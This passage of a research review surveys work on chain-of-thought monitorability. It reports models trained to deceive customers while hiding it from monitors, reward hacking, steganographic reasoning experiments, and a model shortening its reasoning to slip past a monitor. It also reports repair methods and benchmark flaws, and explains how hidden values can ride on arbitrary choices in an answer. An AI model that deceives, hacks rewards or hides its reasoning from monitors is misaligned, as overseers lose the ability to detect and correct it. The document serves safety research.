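Haskins and colleagues also switched off the reasoning. The version that knew about the monitor then deceived customers in 16.6% of all responses, compared with 37.7% when it could reason. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped it deceive, even though the reasoning text usually didn't mention the defect. Hiding was harder when the task depended more on the reasoning. In a test where models had to construct a command to steal credentials, knowing about the monitor reduced detection by only 7.4% on the turns where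 GPT-OSS-120B carried out the theft.

Even this result has a more innocent interpretation. A reader suggested that the model was following its instruction not to disclose internal information, and had extended it to reasoning it believed outsiders could read. Haskins and colleagues acknowledge that the model might only have learned from the documents to avoid certain concepts. The documents also exposed it to facts about monitoring in a much more concentrated form than ordinary pretraining would. The experiment shows that models can learn to hide reasoning without a penalty, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

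Anwar and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-OSS-120B but not in two other models. Qwen3-32B learned to deceive customers, but its reasoning did not hide the deception, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not learn to deceive them.

### Teaching a model to state the reward

If a model never forms a plan to break the rules, a repair may need to supply one that it can write down. Yan and Hewitt do this with reward description training, which doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward:

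1. Train a model on the faulty reward and save its attempts and scores at regular intervals.
2. Show another language model attempts that earned different rewards, and ask it to describe what the reward favours.
3. Generate eight descriptions and keep the one that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt.
4. Restart training with that description in half the prompts, but update the model as if the description had not been there.

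The last step teaches the model to produce the description itself. After this training, models wrote statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution" and then produced one. The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%.

The intervention score rose from 13 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A second score rose from 17 to 59. It measures whether the reasoning reveals that a model trained on the faulty reward, even if a particular output is not a hack. The two scores differ most on the coding task, where a model might plan to fail one test but accidentally fail them all. A flag on that attempt counts as correct under the second score but as a false alarm under the intervention score.

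The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, down from 87%, so the repair made most hacks visible without preventing them. It also caused some false alarms. On the judging task, the description of the matching reward included an instruction to score both responses equally, regardless of quality. The monitor flagged models that repeated this instruction, even though they had trained on the intended reward.

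Another model worked out the description of the faulty reward, and training taught the repaired models to repeat it, so the repair's success doesn't show that the original models had known about the fault and hidden it. A developer might not need the second training run. In one description, the other model called the coding reward "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent", which would be reason enough to inspect the tests.

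### Making the reasoning predict the output

The information reward that Anwar and colleagues proposed in February 2026 needs no labels for misbehaviour. They tested it mainly alongside a monitor penalty, which is a harder test than an unpenalised run. On the Python and mathematics tasks, the monitor's final accuracy came close to its accuracy with a reward that used the true labels. The coverage rating also improved, reaching 2.60 out of 4 on the Python task, against 0.81 with the task reward alone.

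*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a version of this reward to repair models that are already damaged. Anwar and colleagues repaired the Python model that had learned to evade its monitor, as well as models with two other kinds of damage.

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to write less | Rating of the reasoning, out of 4 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
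| Documents about a monitor | False denials flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the model trained to write less, the repair recovered 56% of the accuracy lost on graduate-level science questions while preserving 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered only 24% of the loss on competition mathematics, where accuracy had fallen from 78% to 59% during compression and rose to 64% after the repair.

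The improvement was much larger for the model that had learned from documents. It falsely denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant cases before the repair and 24.5% afterwards. Multiplying each rate by the share of denials the monitor missed shows that undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to 2%. The rate of remaining denials varied considerably between runs, and its average rose during the last 200 of the 700 training steps.

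The monitor might have looked better because the model lied in different scenarios after the repair, so Anwar and colleagues considered only scenarios where the model lied both before and after it. The monitor's detection rate still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%.

Monitorability can improve through revelation, where the model still misbehaves but its reasoning exposes the misbehaviour, or through replacement, where the model reasons differently and behaves better. Reward description training worked mainly through revelation. The information reward worked largely through replacement on the Python task and with the model that had learned from documents, although the remaining hacks and lies also became easier to detect.

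Before its training on documents, GPT-OSS-120B disclosed the defect in 98.8% of cases, so replacement had honest behaviour to restore. In these experiments, the damage appears to have changed what reasoning the model tended to write more than what it could write. A model that hacks in every attempt would be a harder case, because its reasoning could become very informative about the details of each hack without the reward ever favouring honest work. Yan and Hewitt produced such models on the length task, and testing replacement on those models would be useful.

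It is less clear whether the repairs make models depend more on what they write. Anwar and colleagues tested this by letting the compressed model continue from different points in its reasoning and checking whether any passage changed the probability of its answer. The share of chains of thought containing such a passage rose from 37.4% before the repair to at most 41.9% afterwards, but the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially. The repair may make the reasoning easier to read without making the answer depend on it much more.

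None of these studies tested a repair at frontier scale. GPT-OSS-120B was the largest model they repaired, usually with a few hundred training steps, and the newer OpenAI models served only as monitors, judges or writers of reward descriptions. Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet established whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

A more capable model might also try to exploit the information reward. To test this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B during training that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The model repeated its answer at least twice in 55% of its chains of thought, compared with 4% when it was not told this. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases, and the information measure did not meaningfully increase. Repetition is a poor way to raise this reward because it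 adds nothing when every attempt at a problem gives the same answer.

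## Whether models can learn to compute in hidden or encoded text

In most of the cases described so far, a model hid something by leaving it out. A model cannot leave out reasoning it needs to finish the task, so to hide that, it would have to use steganographic reasoning, which is disguised as text about something else.

### Early evidence

In an early demonstration on a toy task, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's views. The user's biography revealed those views only indirectly, by giving a birth year and the user's opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out which election this was before choosing an answer.

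In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, one version of the model recorded the election year in an innocuous feature of its reply, using a code they had made up, and then answered. It matched users' views more often than a version that answered immediately. A control version that included the same feature but picked it at random did no better than the version that answered immediately, so the improvement came from the recorded year rather than the extra text. However, two of the six training runs failed, and the model only had to store one result with 18 possible values. Roger and Greenblatt call this encoded reasoning, but it is closer to single-step steganographic reasoning because the reply looked ordinary.

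*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) studied messages instead of calculations. Schulz and colleagues cite it as showing that steganographic messaging can emerge when reinforcement learning penalises what a monitor catches. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) adds that prompted messages in the same study carried up to about 4.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 24 possible messages.

Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, looked for hidden calculation in frontier models and found a slight effect. GPT-4.5 had to track a system with two possible states through 3 to 12 updates while writing about another topic. When told to hide its working, it gave the correct final state about 75.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% without that instruction.

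### Showing that hidden text does real work

Schulz and colleagues build their tests from three parts: an ordinary request, a hidden step-by-step calculation, and a scheme, which is a rule for recording the calculation's results in the answer to the request. Steganographic reasoning requires all three. In the messaging tests, the prompt supplies the results, and the encoded reasoning tests have no ordinary request.

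The hidden text was in the model's answer. The researchers switched off its chain of thought because models have limited control over it, so a failure there might have come from poor control rather than an inability to reason in disguise. GPT-5-mini monitored the answers and rated how suspicious each one was from 1 to 10. Answers rated 3 or lower counted as covert. The monitor did not know how the text was hidden, and a monitor that did could have decoded most of these answers.

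A correct hidden record does not prove that the model used it to reach its answer. A model can do a short calculation in its activations and then write down the results, so that the hidden text only communicates them. Schulz and colleagues therefore compare the accuracy of the model's final answers with a no-reasoning baseline, which is the same model's accuracy when it answers immediately. If accuracy with the hidden working doesn't beat that baseline, there is no sign that the working helped.

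The type of calculation matters too. One of their tasks is to keep a running total that wraps round to zero, which a transformer can compute in parallel without writing anything. Another is to track a ball under one of five cups as a series of moves rearranges them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a network with a fixed number of layers can track the ball silently for only a limited number of moves, and needs written working for longer sequences.

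Error injection is a more direct check. The researchers change one value in the hidden record and let the model continue. Suppose a running total that wraps round at 3 stands at 0, and the next number is 2. If the recorded 0 is changed to 1, a model that reads its record will write 0 next, because 1 + 2 wraps round to 0. A model that recalculates everything silently will write the correct value, 2.

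A baseline can still be misleading if its prompt gives the model less information. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated Zolkowski and colleagues' experiment on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions for hiding the working also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt. Adding that explanation to the baseline raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. One of the two hiding schemes then had no significant advantage over the baseline in any model.

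The other scheme kept an advantage of 3.7 points in one model and 5.3 in another, over about 4,000 attempts each. But the decoded text matched the correct states no more often than chance, so the models weren't using the scheme. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to follow it made the models go through the task one move at a time, but they haven't tested this.

Error injection also requires researchers to know the scheme, which they might not if a model invented its own. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a measure for such cases:

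steganographic gap = improvement for a model that can decode the text − improvement for a similar model that cannot

Suppose a text raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 90%, but a comparable model's only from 50% to 55%. The 35-point difference in gains suggests that the text contains something only the first model can use. Choosing the comparison model is hard because a weaker model might benefit less even from ordinary reasoning, while a copy of the first model might also know the code.

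### Results from prompting

Schulz and colleagues gave eight models a scheme and two worked examples, then asked them to hide ten-step calculations in replies to real chatbot requests. The study left out Claude models, which often refused. Several models could hide values they were given. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, recorded 87% of them correctly with an average suspiciousness of 1.2. When the models had to track the ball under the cups, none was both accurate and covert.

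The models usually recorded the first few values correctly and did no better than chance on the rest, as they would if they had calculated a few steps silently and then written them down. On the cup task, no model did better with hidden reasoning than with no reasoning. GPT-5.5 did beat the no-reasoning baseline with encoded reasoning, and worked examples improved its encoded reasoning, but up to five examples did not improve its steganographic reasoning.

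Karpov reached a similar result with five Claude and GPT models. Each model could nearly always solve the problems with open reasoning but seldom without it. Karpov also had the models write 400 full stops before answering, because extra text of any kind might help them calculate. Hidden working counted as a success only if the answer was right and the monitor missed the working. No model did better with hidden working than with full stops. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 128 problems only with full stops and on none only with hidden working. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 14 and 11.

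Some of these failures were refusals, and in others the model ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, so the results partly reflect the models' willingness to follow the instruction. Hiding known numbers was much easier. In a separate test of 34 models, Claude Opus 4.5 hid every sequence of eight single digits without a mistake, although it did worse with longer numbers.

Schulz and colleagues found one exception, a task whose answer contains many arbitrary choices. A model can make these choices in almost any way without making the answer worse, so it can use them to record values. Given a scheme for doing this and eight worked examples, GPT-5.5 tracked a two-state system through 24 updates and gave the right final state 92% of the time. Its no-reasoning baseline was 46%, and guessing would give 50%. The other eight models in this test, which included Claude Sonnet 5, all lost track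 of the state before the end.

### Results from reinforcement learning

Prompting may underestimate what a model could learn to do, so Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B by reinforcement learning. The prompt gave the model the scheme, and the model had to track a two-state system through five updates. The reward rose with the share of values it recorded correctly and fell as the monitor became more suspicious.

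Encoded reasoning became nearly perfect almost immediately, and messaging did within about 100 training steps. Steganographic reasoning was only 69% accurate at its last evaluation, after 760 steps. A model that recorded the first two values correctly and guessed the other three would score 70%. The errors roughly fit that pattern, since the first value was always right and values from the third onwards were near chance. Pressure from the monitor can't explain the failure, because messaging faced the same pressure.

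The researchers' scheme might have suited the model badly, so they also let the model design its own. Encoded reasoning then reached 98% within 100 steps, and messaging reached 99% within 140. Steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59% from step 100 until the last evaluation at step 280. There may be a better scheme that the model did not find.

On the convenient task, the same model learned steganographic reasoning in about 20 training steps. Its accuracy on a calculation with nine updates rose from chance to 100%, while its text became less suspicious. The type of cover text made more difference than hundreds of extra training steps had on general text.

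### Comparing two model sizes

The successful run rewarded every value in the hidden record. Real training would not do this, because graders check results and can't identify what a model has hidden. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the run, rewarding only the final answer but keeping the scheme in the prompt and the pressure from the monitor. They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, the same way.

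| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Near chance, averaging 54% | 100% by step 30 |
| Hidden record | Near chance | Rose to 100% |
| Length of run | 40 steps | 40 steps |

The larger model learned to record every intermediate value correctly, even though only the final answer earned accuracy reward. Of these experiments, this one came closest to showing hidden reasoning emerge because it was useful. But the researchers had told the model how to record the values, so the run doesn't show that the model would have invented a scheme itself.

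The comparison is also only weak evidence that steganographic reasoning requires a large model. The smaller model had already learned the same calculation when it was rewarded for every value. It failed to discover the method from a reward for the final answer, which is hard to learn from because a guess is right half the time and then earns as much as a real calculation. *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL* describes a similar problem with encoded reasoning in a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned quickly once the prompt suggested a solution.

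The larger model may have started training with an advantage. In the prompting test with 24 updates, it kept an accurate record until around the 12th, while most of the others lost track within the first few. The training task had only nine updates, so the larger model may have produced useful attempts from the beginning. This is a guess, and the prompts in the two tasks differed.

The larger model's text did not meet the researchers' standard for covertness either. Its suspiciousness score averaged 5.2 over the run and about 4 near the end, above the threshold of 3. The score was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have produced covert text.

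Schulz and colleagues show only one run for each model, and the two models come from different generations of the Qwen family. Repeating both runs several times and training the smaller model for longer would help show whether size changes what a model can learn or mainly how soon it learns it.

### Results from supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from completed examples, so it does not have to discover the method itself. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models with between 30 billion and 975 billion parameters on text that already contained correct hidden records. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95% of values correctly in new examples. For models that did not reach 95%, the table gives the length of the run and the final accuracy. Guessing would score 33% on the running total and 20% on the cups.

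| Model | Total: messaging | Total: steganographic reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Over 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Over 19,000 (50%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Over 1,400 (40%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | Over 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
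| Inkling | 1,000 | Over 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. So combining calculation with disguise was much harder for models to learn than either alone, even with correct examples to imitate.

Success was not clearly related to model size. Inkling, the largest model, failed on the running total, but its run stopped at 2,000 steps, before the point where the much smaller Inkling-Small had succeeded. Qwen3.6-35B failed on the cups, also after a short run. Both may have failed because training was too short. The failures of GPT-OSS-120B and Lightning-30B are more informative because those models trained for about ten times as many steps as messaging had needed.

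Progress can also be sudden. On the running total, Qwen3.6-35B completed no nine-value records correctly until step 4,300, and stayed below 10% until about step 9,500. Within about 900 more steps, it completed more than 90% correctly. A researcher who stopped at step 9,000 would probably have concluded that the model could not learn the task. The same model learned steganographic reasoning on the convenient task by its first evaluation, at step 100.

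Error injection suggests that the successful models relied on their hidden records for longer calculations. When the researchers changed one of the first four values in Qwen3.6-35B's running total, between 2.5% and 45% of later values reflected the error. When they changed the fifth value or a later one, 80% to 95% did. The model could apparently recalculate a few steps internally but had to read its record for longer calculations. In the two successful reinforcement learning runs on the convenient task, 84% and 71% of later values reflected the error.

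The evidence that Nemotron-3-Super used its records is weaker. On the running total, 43% of its later values returned to the correct total and only 28% followed the error, so much of its high accuracy may come from silent calculation. Changing a record also puts a model in a situation it did not meet in training. Schulz and colleagues think there is good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models used their records.

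### Why the combination is difficult

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning requires too much work at each token. The network has to read the last hidden value, calculate the next one, record it, and continue a sensible answer to the original request. Sending a hidden message is easier because it requires no calculation, and encoded reasoning is easier because the text doesn't also have to answer the request. The convenient task makes hiding the values easier because the choices that carry them need no thought of their own. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

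If it is right, the ordinary-looking text most worth checking for hidden calculation is text in which the model can make many choices without affecting the quality of its work. Schulz and colleagues point out that transcripts of working agents contain many such choices. A result on general prose may therefore make these transcripts look safer than they are.

One possible defence is to have another model paraphrase the text, which Roger and Greenblatt tested on hiding schemes they built. Under the right conditions, no more than about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte survived on average. Recording which of five cups a ball is under takes about 2.3 bits, so at that rate a ten-step record would need nearly 8 kilobytes of text. Paraphrasing would probably work less well on the convenient task, because the arbitrary choices are part of the answer and a faithful paraphrase would keep them.

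### Evidence from frontier models

The study by Schulz and colleagues made steganographic reasoning easier to learn than it would be in ordinary training. The researchers asked for it explicitly, usually supplied the scheme, and used calculations much simpler than the reasoning needed to plan a serious attack. A model that fails under these conditions seems unlikely to learn steganographic reasoning by accident. But the researchers could only prompt the frontier models and used their strongest training methods on weaker ones, so the study can't rule out that a frontier model would learn it with training.

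The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations indicate Astra cannot use unrelated text to hide reasoning that its answers depend on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the company has seen no evidence of such reasoning. Astra therefore does not appear to have learned to do this in its normal training.

Astra can produce text that resembles steganographic reasoning. In one example, OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, and it described a quiet room before correctly identifying a historical official. Recalling a name probably doesn't require written reasoning, so the description may not have contained any hidden reasoning. Frontier models can also hide information they already have. In a test that required leaking confidential figures, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed them more subtly than Astra, which usually put them in obvious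 codes.

OpenAI concludes that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That category grows as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

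## How readable reasoning changes with model size and training

As models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, their control over what they write in their chain of thought may also change, and so may the amount a monitor can learn from that text. Researchers have measured both across many models, which lets them look for trends. None of these studies applied monitor pressure, so the trends describe reasoning that nobody penalised.

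### Control over the chain of thought

A model that knows a monitor is reading its reasoning might change that reasoning to avoid being flagged. Testing this directly would require a model that already pursues misaligned goals on its own. In March 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a more practical test called CoT-Control. It gives a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to each sentence. The score, called controllability, is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction. The test has more than 13,000 tasks drawn from exam questions, tool use and software engineering.

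OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about their reasoning. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they had probably understood it. They controlled their final answers much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.9% on its output and 2.7% on its chain of thought, according to the website Greverse. Developers train models to follow instructions in their answers and mostly leave the reasoning ungraded, which may explain the gap, but OpenAI says it does not yet understand the cause.

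Controllability rose with model size in two families of open-weight models, although the effect tapered off among the largest. It fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell by more than a factor of ten during the reinforcement learning of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The last two trends may be partly the same. Suppose a model follows a rule in 98% of its sentences. If slips are independent, it will write 20 sentences without a slip 67% of the time, but 200 sentences only 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer, so the score could fall sharply even if the model followed the rule in the same share of sentences. The tenfold fall also comes from a single small model.

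OpenAI treats controllability as an early warning. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, it has reported controllability in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It warns that a low score does not guarantee high monitorability, because direct pressure on the chain of thought could still make the reasoning harder to monitor.

### Omission and restyling

An average over all the instructions can also mislead, because they test different abilities. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared how twelve models ranked on eight instructions. Six were to add something to the reasoning or change its style, and two were to leave something out.

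Models that did well on one of the six tasks tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Results on the two omission tasks were also correlated, at 0.74. The average correlation between the six tasks and the two omission tasks was −0.29. With only twelve models, a single correlation must be stronger than about 0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the link between the two omission tasks is better established than the negative relation between the groups.

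Models that were good at adding or restyling text were mostly easier to monitor, while models that were good at omitting it were often harder to monitor, depending on the test. OpenAI's penalised agent used omission in 2025, so this is probably the ability developers should watch most closely. But adding or restyling text may matter too. Van Deventer and colleagues point out that Haskins and colleagues trained models on documents about monitoring and found that some kinds of control predicted which models would hide their reasoning. These included the ability to start each sentence in a set way, which is an addition task, but not the ability to change between capital and lowercase letters.

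Models can also do better than their low scores suggest. Much of the difficulty was in starting to write in the requested way, rather than in keeping it up. Without retraining, Van Deventer and colleagues raised one model's average compliance from 8% to 49% and another's from 3% to 37%. The gains were mainly in addition and restyling, and were less consistent for omission.

### Monitorability across models

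Controllability concerns what a model could do if it tried. Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, measures what a monitor can learn from reasoning that the model writes normally. Its 13 evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
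- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The table compares the main results with those for controllability.

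| What increases | Controllability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Rose in two open-weight families | Lower than in smaller models that reasoned longer and were about as capable |
| Reinforcement learning | Fell more than tenfold in one 7-billion-parameter model | Rose early, then changed little in two frontier runs |
| Length of reasoning | Fell | Rose |

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at settings where they reached similar capability. The smaller models wrote more to reach that capability, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger model would be harder to monitor if it wrote as much.

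Xiong and colleagues also saw monitorability rise early in reinforcement learning, in models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. OpenAI examined only two frontier runs and says that much larger runs could reduce monitorability.

OpenAI gave the monitor more reasoning to read by asking models follow-up questions about what they had just done. This generally made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had reasoned only briefly at first. The models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user, and the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only their answers to the follow-up questions.

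Most of the frontier models were fairly easy to monitor on average, but monitorability varied widely between behaviours. It was very low on a test of sycophancy, in which a model may adjust its moral judgement to please the user.

### Doubts about the tests

Some apparent changes in monitorability come from the way researchers calculate it. In an intervention evaluation, Guan and colleagues sample 30 answers with a hint and 30 without it. They originally kept every question on which the hinted answer was more common with the hint. But if a hint has no effect, chance alone will produce such a difference on nearly half the questions, and a monitor that correctly finds no influence on those questions will be marked wrong.

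This happened in a test of deliberate underperformance, where monitorability seemed to drop late in a frontier training run. By then the model was hardly underperforming on purpose, so a monitor had little to find, and the original scoring method made the model look harder to monitor when it was misbehaving less. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the answers to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score. Under the new method, fewer than 10% of the questions qualify after about step 600, which is too few to report a score.

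Comparing models is also difficult because the qualifying questions differ from model to model, according to outside researchers who have used the released tests. When they ran three DeepSeek models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, only about a fifth of the competition mathematics questions and about a sixth of the graduate-level science questions qualified. A trend across models could therefore partly reflect differences in the questions scored.

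The same researchers question the labels in a coding test with supposedly impossible limits. The test labels any passing program as cheating, but it sets some limits by scaling down the length of a reference solution, which may be far from the shortest possible. Under one limit of 96 characters, a model wrote an honest solution in 93. When the researchers counted only clear cases of cheating, the monitor's score on two versions of the test rose by about 17 percentage points. OpenAI found a similar problem in a test of whether models ask for confirmation before acting. Most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader about which actions had required confirmation.

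Only the outcome-property evaluations measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour. The other two types measure whether a model mentions an influence on its answer and whether it writes out its steps. It isn't clear how well either predicts whether a monitor will catch a harmful action.

Researchers have not settled on a score either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the lenient adjustment for hints but no true negative rate. A monitor that flagged every attempt would therefore get a perfect score, so these results can't be compared with the product that Guan and colleagues use as their score.

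### The newest frontier models

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has far more control over its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. Length strongly affects the score, so OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length. In those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier maximum of 15.4%, which covered all lengths and a wider set of tasks. The increase appeared in all eight types of instruction, not only those that asked for restyling.

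Astra also reversed the earlier trend for reinforcement learning, since its controllability rose during that training. OpenAI is investigating why. It is fairly confident that its graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that the new architecture does not account for the change. It found that as controllability rose, Astra also got better at completing tasks without written reasoning.

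Monitorability fell over the same generation. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, except in two tests. In one of them, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning justified those answers on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion.

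The apparent size of the drop depends on how the models are compared. At the same medium effort setting, Astra writes much less than its predecessor and scores lower on almost every test. Comparing reasoning of equal length helps explain the loss, but a company that runs a model at medium effort still has to monitor the short reasoning produced at that setting.

Astra's actions and final answers were more informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same health questions, for example, its answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion. This did not make up for its less informative reasoning, and a monitor that could read everything still generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness of monitoring may also matter more than it used to. Greverse found that telling earlier models they were being monitored raised controllability by at most four percentage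 points. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra the same thing made it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which sometimes got it past a monitor that read only the reasoning.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon similarly finds that the model's reasoning is readable by default, but that it can often avoid detection when it has an incentive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks.

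### Computation between written tokens

Astra's release also led to a dispute about its architecture. The Information, a technology publication, reported that the model used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. In this design, information goes back through some of the same layers before the model writes the next token. Understanding AI explains that a 100-layer model that runs through its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory.

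The additional passes produce no text, so a monitor can't read them. They also let a model do more computation before it has to write out its reasoning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about OpenAI making the technique normal, which might lead other companies to take it much further.

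OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. He agreed that monitoring was becoming harder, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* calls the statement about depth reassuring, because a 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that doesn't loop.

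A developer can't easily add layers to a finished model, but it might be able to run a looped model for more passes after little or no further training. Ryan Greenblatt compared this to a dial that OpenAI may have set low for now. It is uncertain whether running more passes would be worthwhile. An AI-written literature summary in the same post describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that used 32 passes on average. The largest looped model it lists, with 20 billion parameters, used two.

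A company could answer some of these questions by publishing its model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of successive computations that never passes through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. Google DeepMind researchers first defined this measure, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops it. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits this depth, however much the model writes.

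That limit might not hold for every looped design. A transformer processing a new token reads stored results from earlier tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that in some looped models, an early pass on one token can read the stored result of a late pass on the previous token. A calculation could then continue from token to token without appearing in the words, which could be filler, and the opaque depth would grow with the length of the text.

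OpenAI has not said whether Astra stores results in this way, or whether Pachocki's figure refers to one token or a whole response. One reader of the post replied that OpenAI's statements would be close to lies if Astra worked this way, but no published evidence shows that it does.

The post describes a test of how long a chain of arithmetic models could complete when they had to give the result immediately. At a 50% success rate, Astra managed chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4. Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, but its lead over the other models was still about threefold in versions of the test designed to prevent this.

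A sevenfold gain over GPT-4 may be compatible with at most a doubling of depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without writing. On that estimate, twice as many layers would lengthen such tasks about sixfold. The calculation is loose, because the estimate measures tasks in human working time rather than steps of arithmetic, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Still, it shows that a limit allowing only a modest increase in depth can allow a large increase in silent reasoning. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the same post, asked specialists in circuit complexity about this, and they thought a limit on depth was useful only if it was very low.

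Better training could also teach a model to use the same depth more fully, so the arithmetic results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of everything else that changed between the models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) comes closer to comparing two models that differ mainly in architecture. It studies another unusual design, a diffusion model, which refines many tokens together instead of writing them strictly one at a time. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model, even though its chains of thought were shorter. However, it never misbehaved on the one outcome-property test available, so the comparison doesn't show how easily a monitor would detect its misbehaviour.

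### Why "larger" is not one variable

A new frontier model usually has more parameters and more reinforcement learning than the last one, and it may also reason at a different length or have a new architecture. In the open-weight studies, extra parameters raised controllability and reinforcement learning lowered it. A developer that increased both could therefore get a model with more or less control over its reasoning, depending on how much it increased each. Comparing two released models of different sizes would not show which change caused a difference in controllability.

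The more informative studies vary one thing at a time. OpenAI varied the amount of pretraining across its family of models and kept the reinforcement learning tasks the same, while the OLMo result comes from tracking one model of fixed size through reinforcement learning. Neither shows how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. Astra suggests they might interact, because the same kind of training lowered controllability in a small model and raised it in a very large one.

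One possible explanation is that a small model needs most of its written reasoning to solve the problem. Reinforcement learning makes it better at using the text that way, which leaves less room to follow an unrelated instruction. A model that can solve the problem silently can write almost anything. This fits OpenAI's finding that Astra's control increased along with its ability to work without writing, but a correlation in one model is weak support. Researchers could test this by putting several sizes of one model family through the same reinforcement learning and measuring both abilities at regular intervals. If the explanation is right, controllability should fall in models that still need the text and begin to rise in those that no longer need it.

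## Whether small-scale results carry over to frontier training

Reinforcement learning lowered one small model's control over its reasoning but raised Astra's, so a trend found in small models can reverse in large ones. Since 2023, Anthropic has argued for the stronger claim that some safety research is impossible without models near the frontier.

### The argument for frontier access

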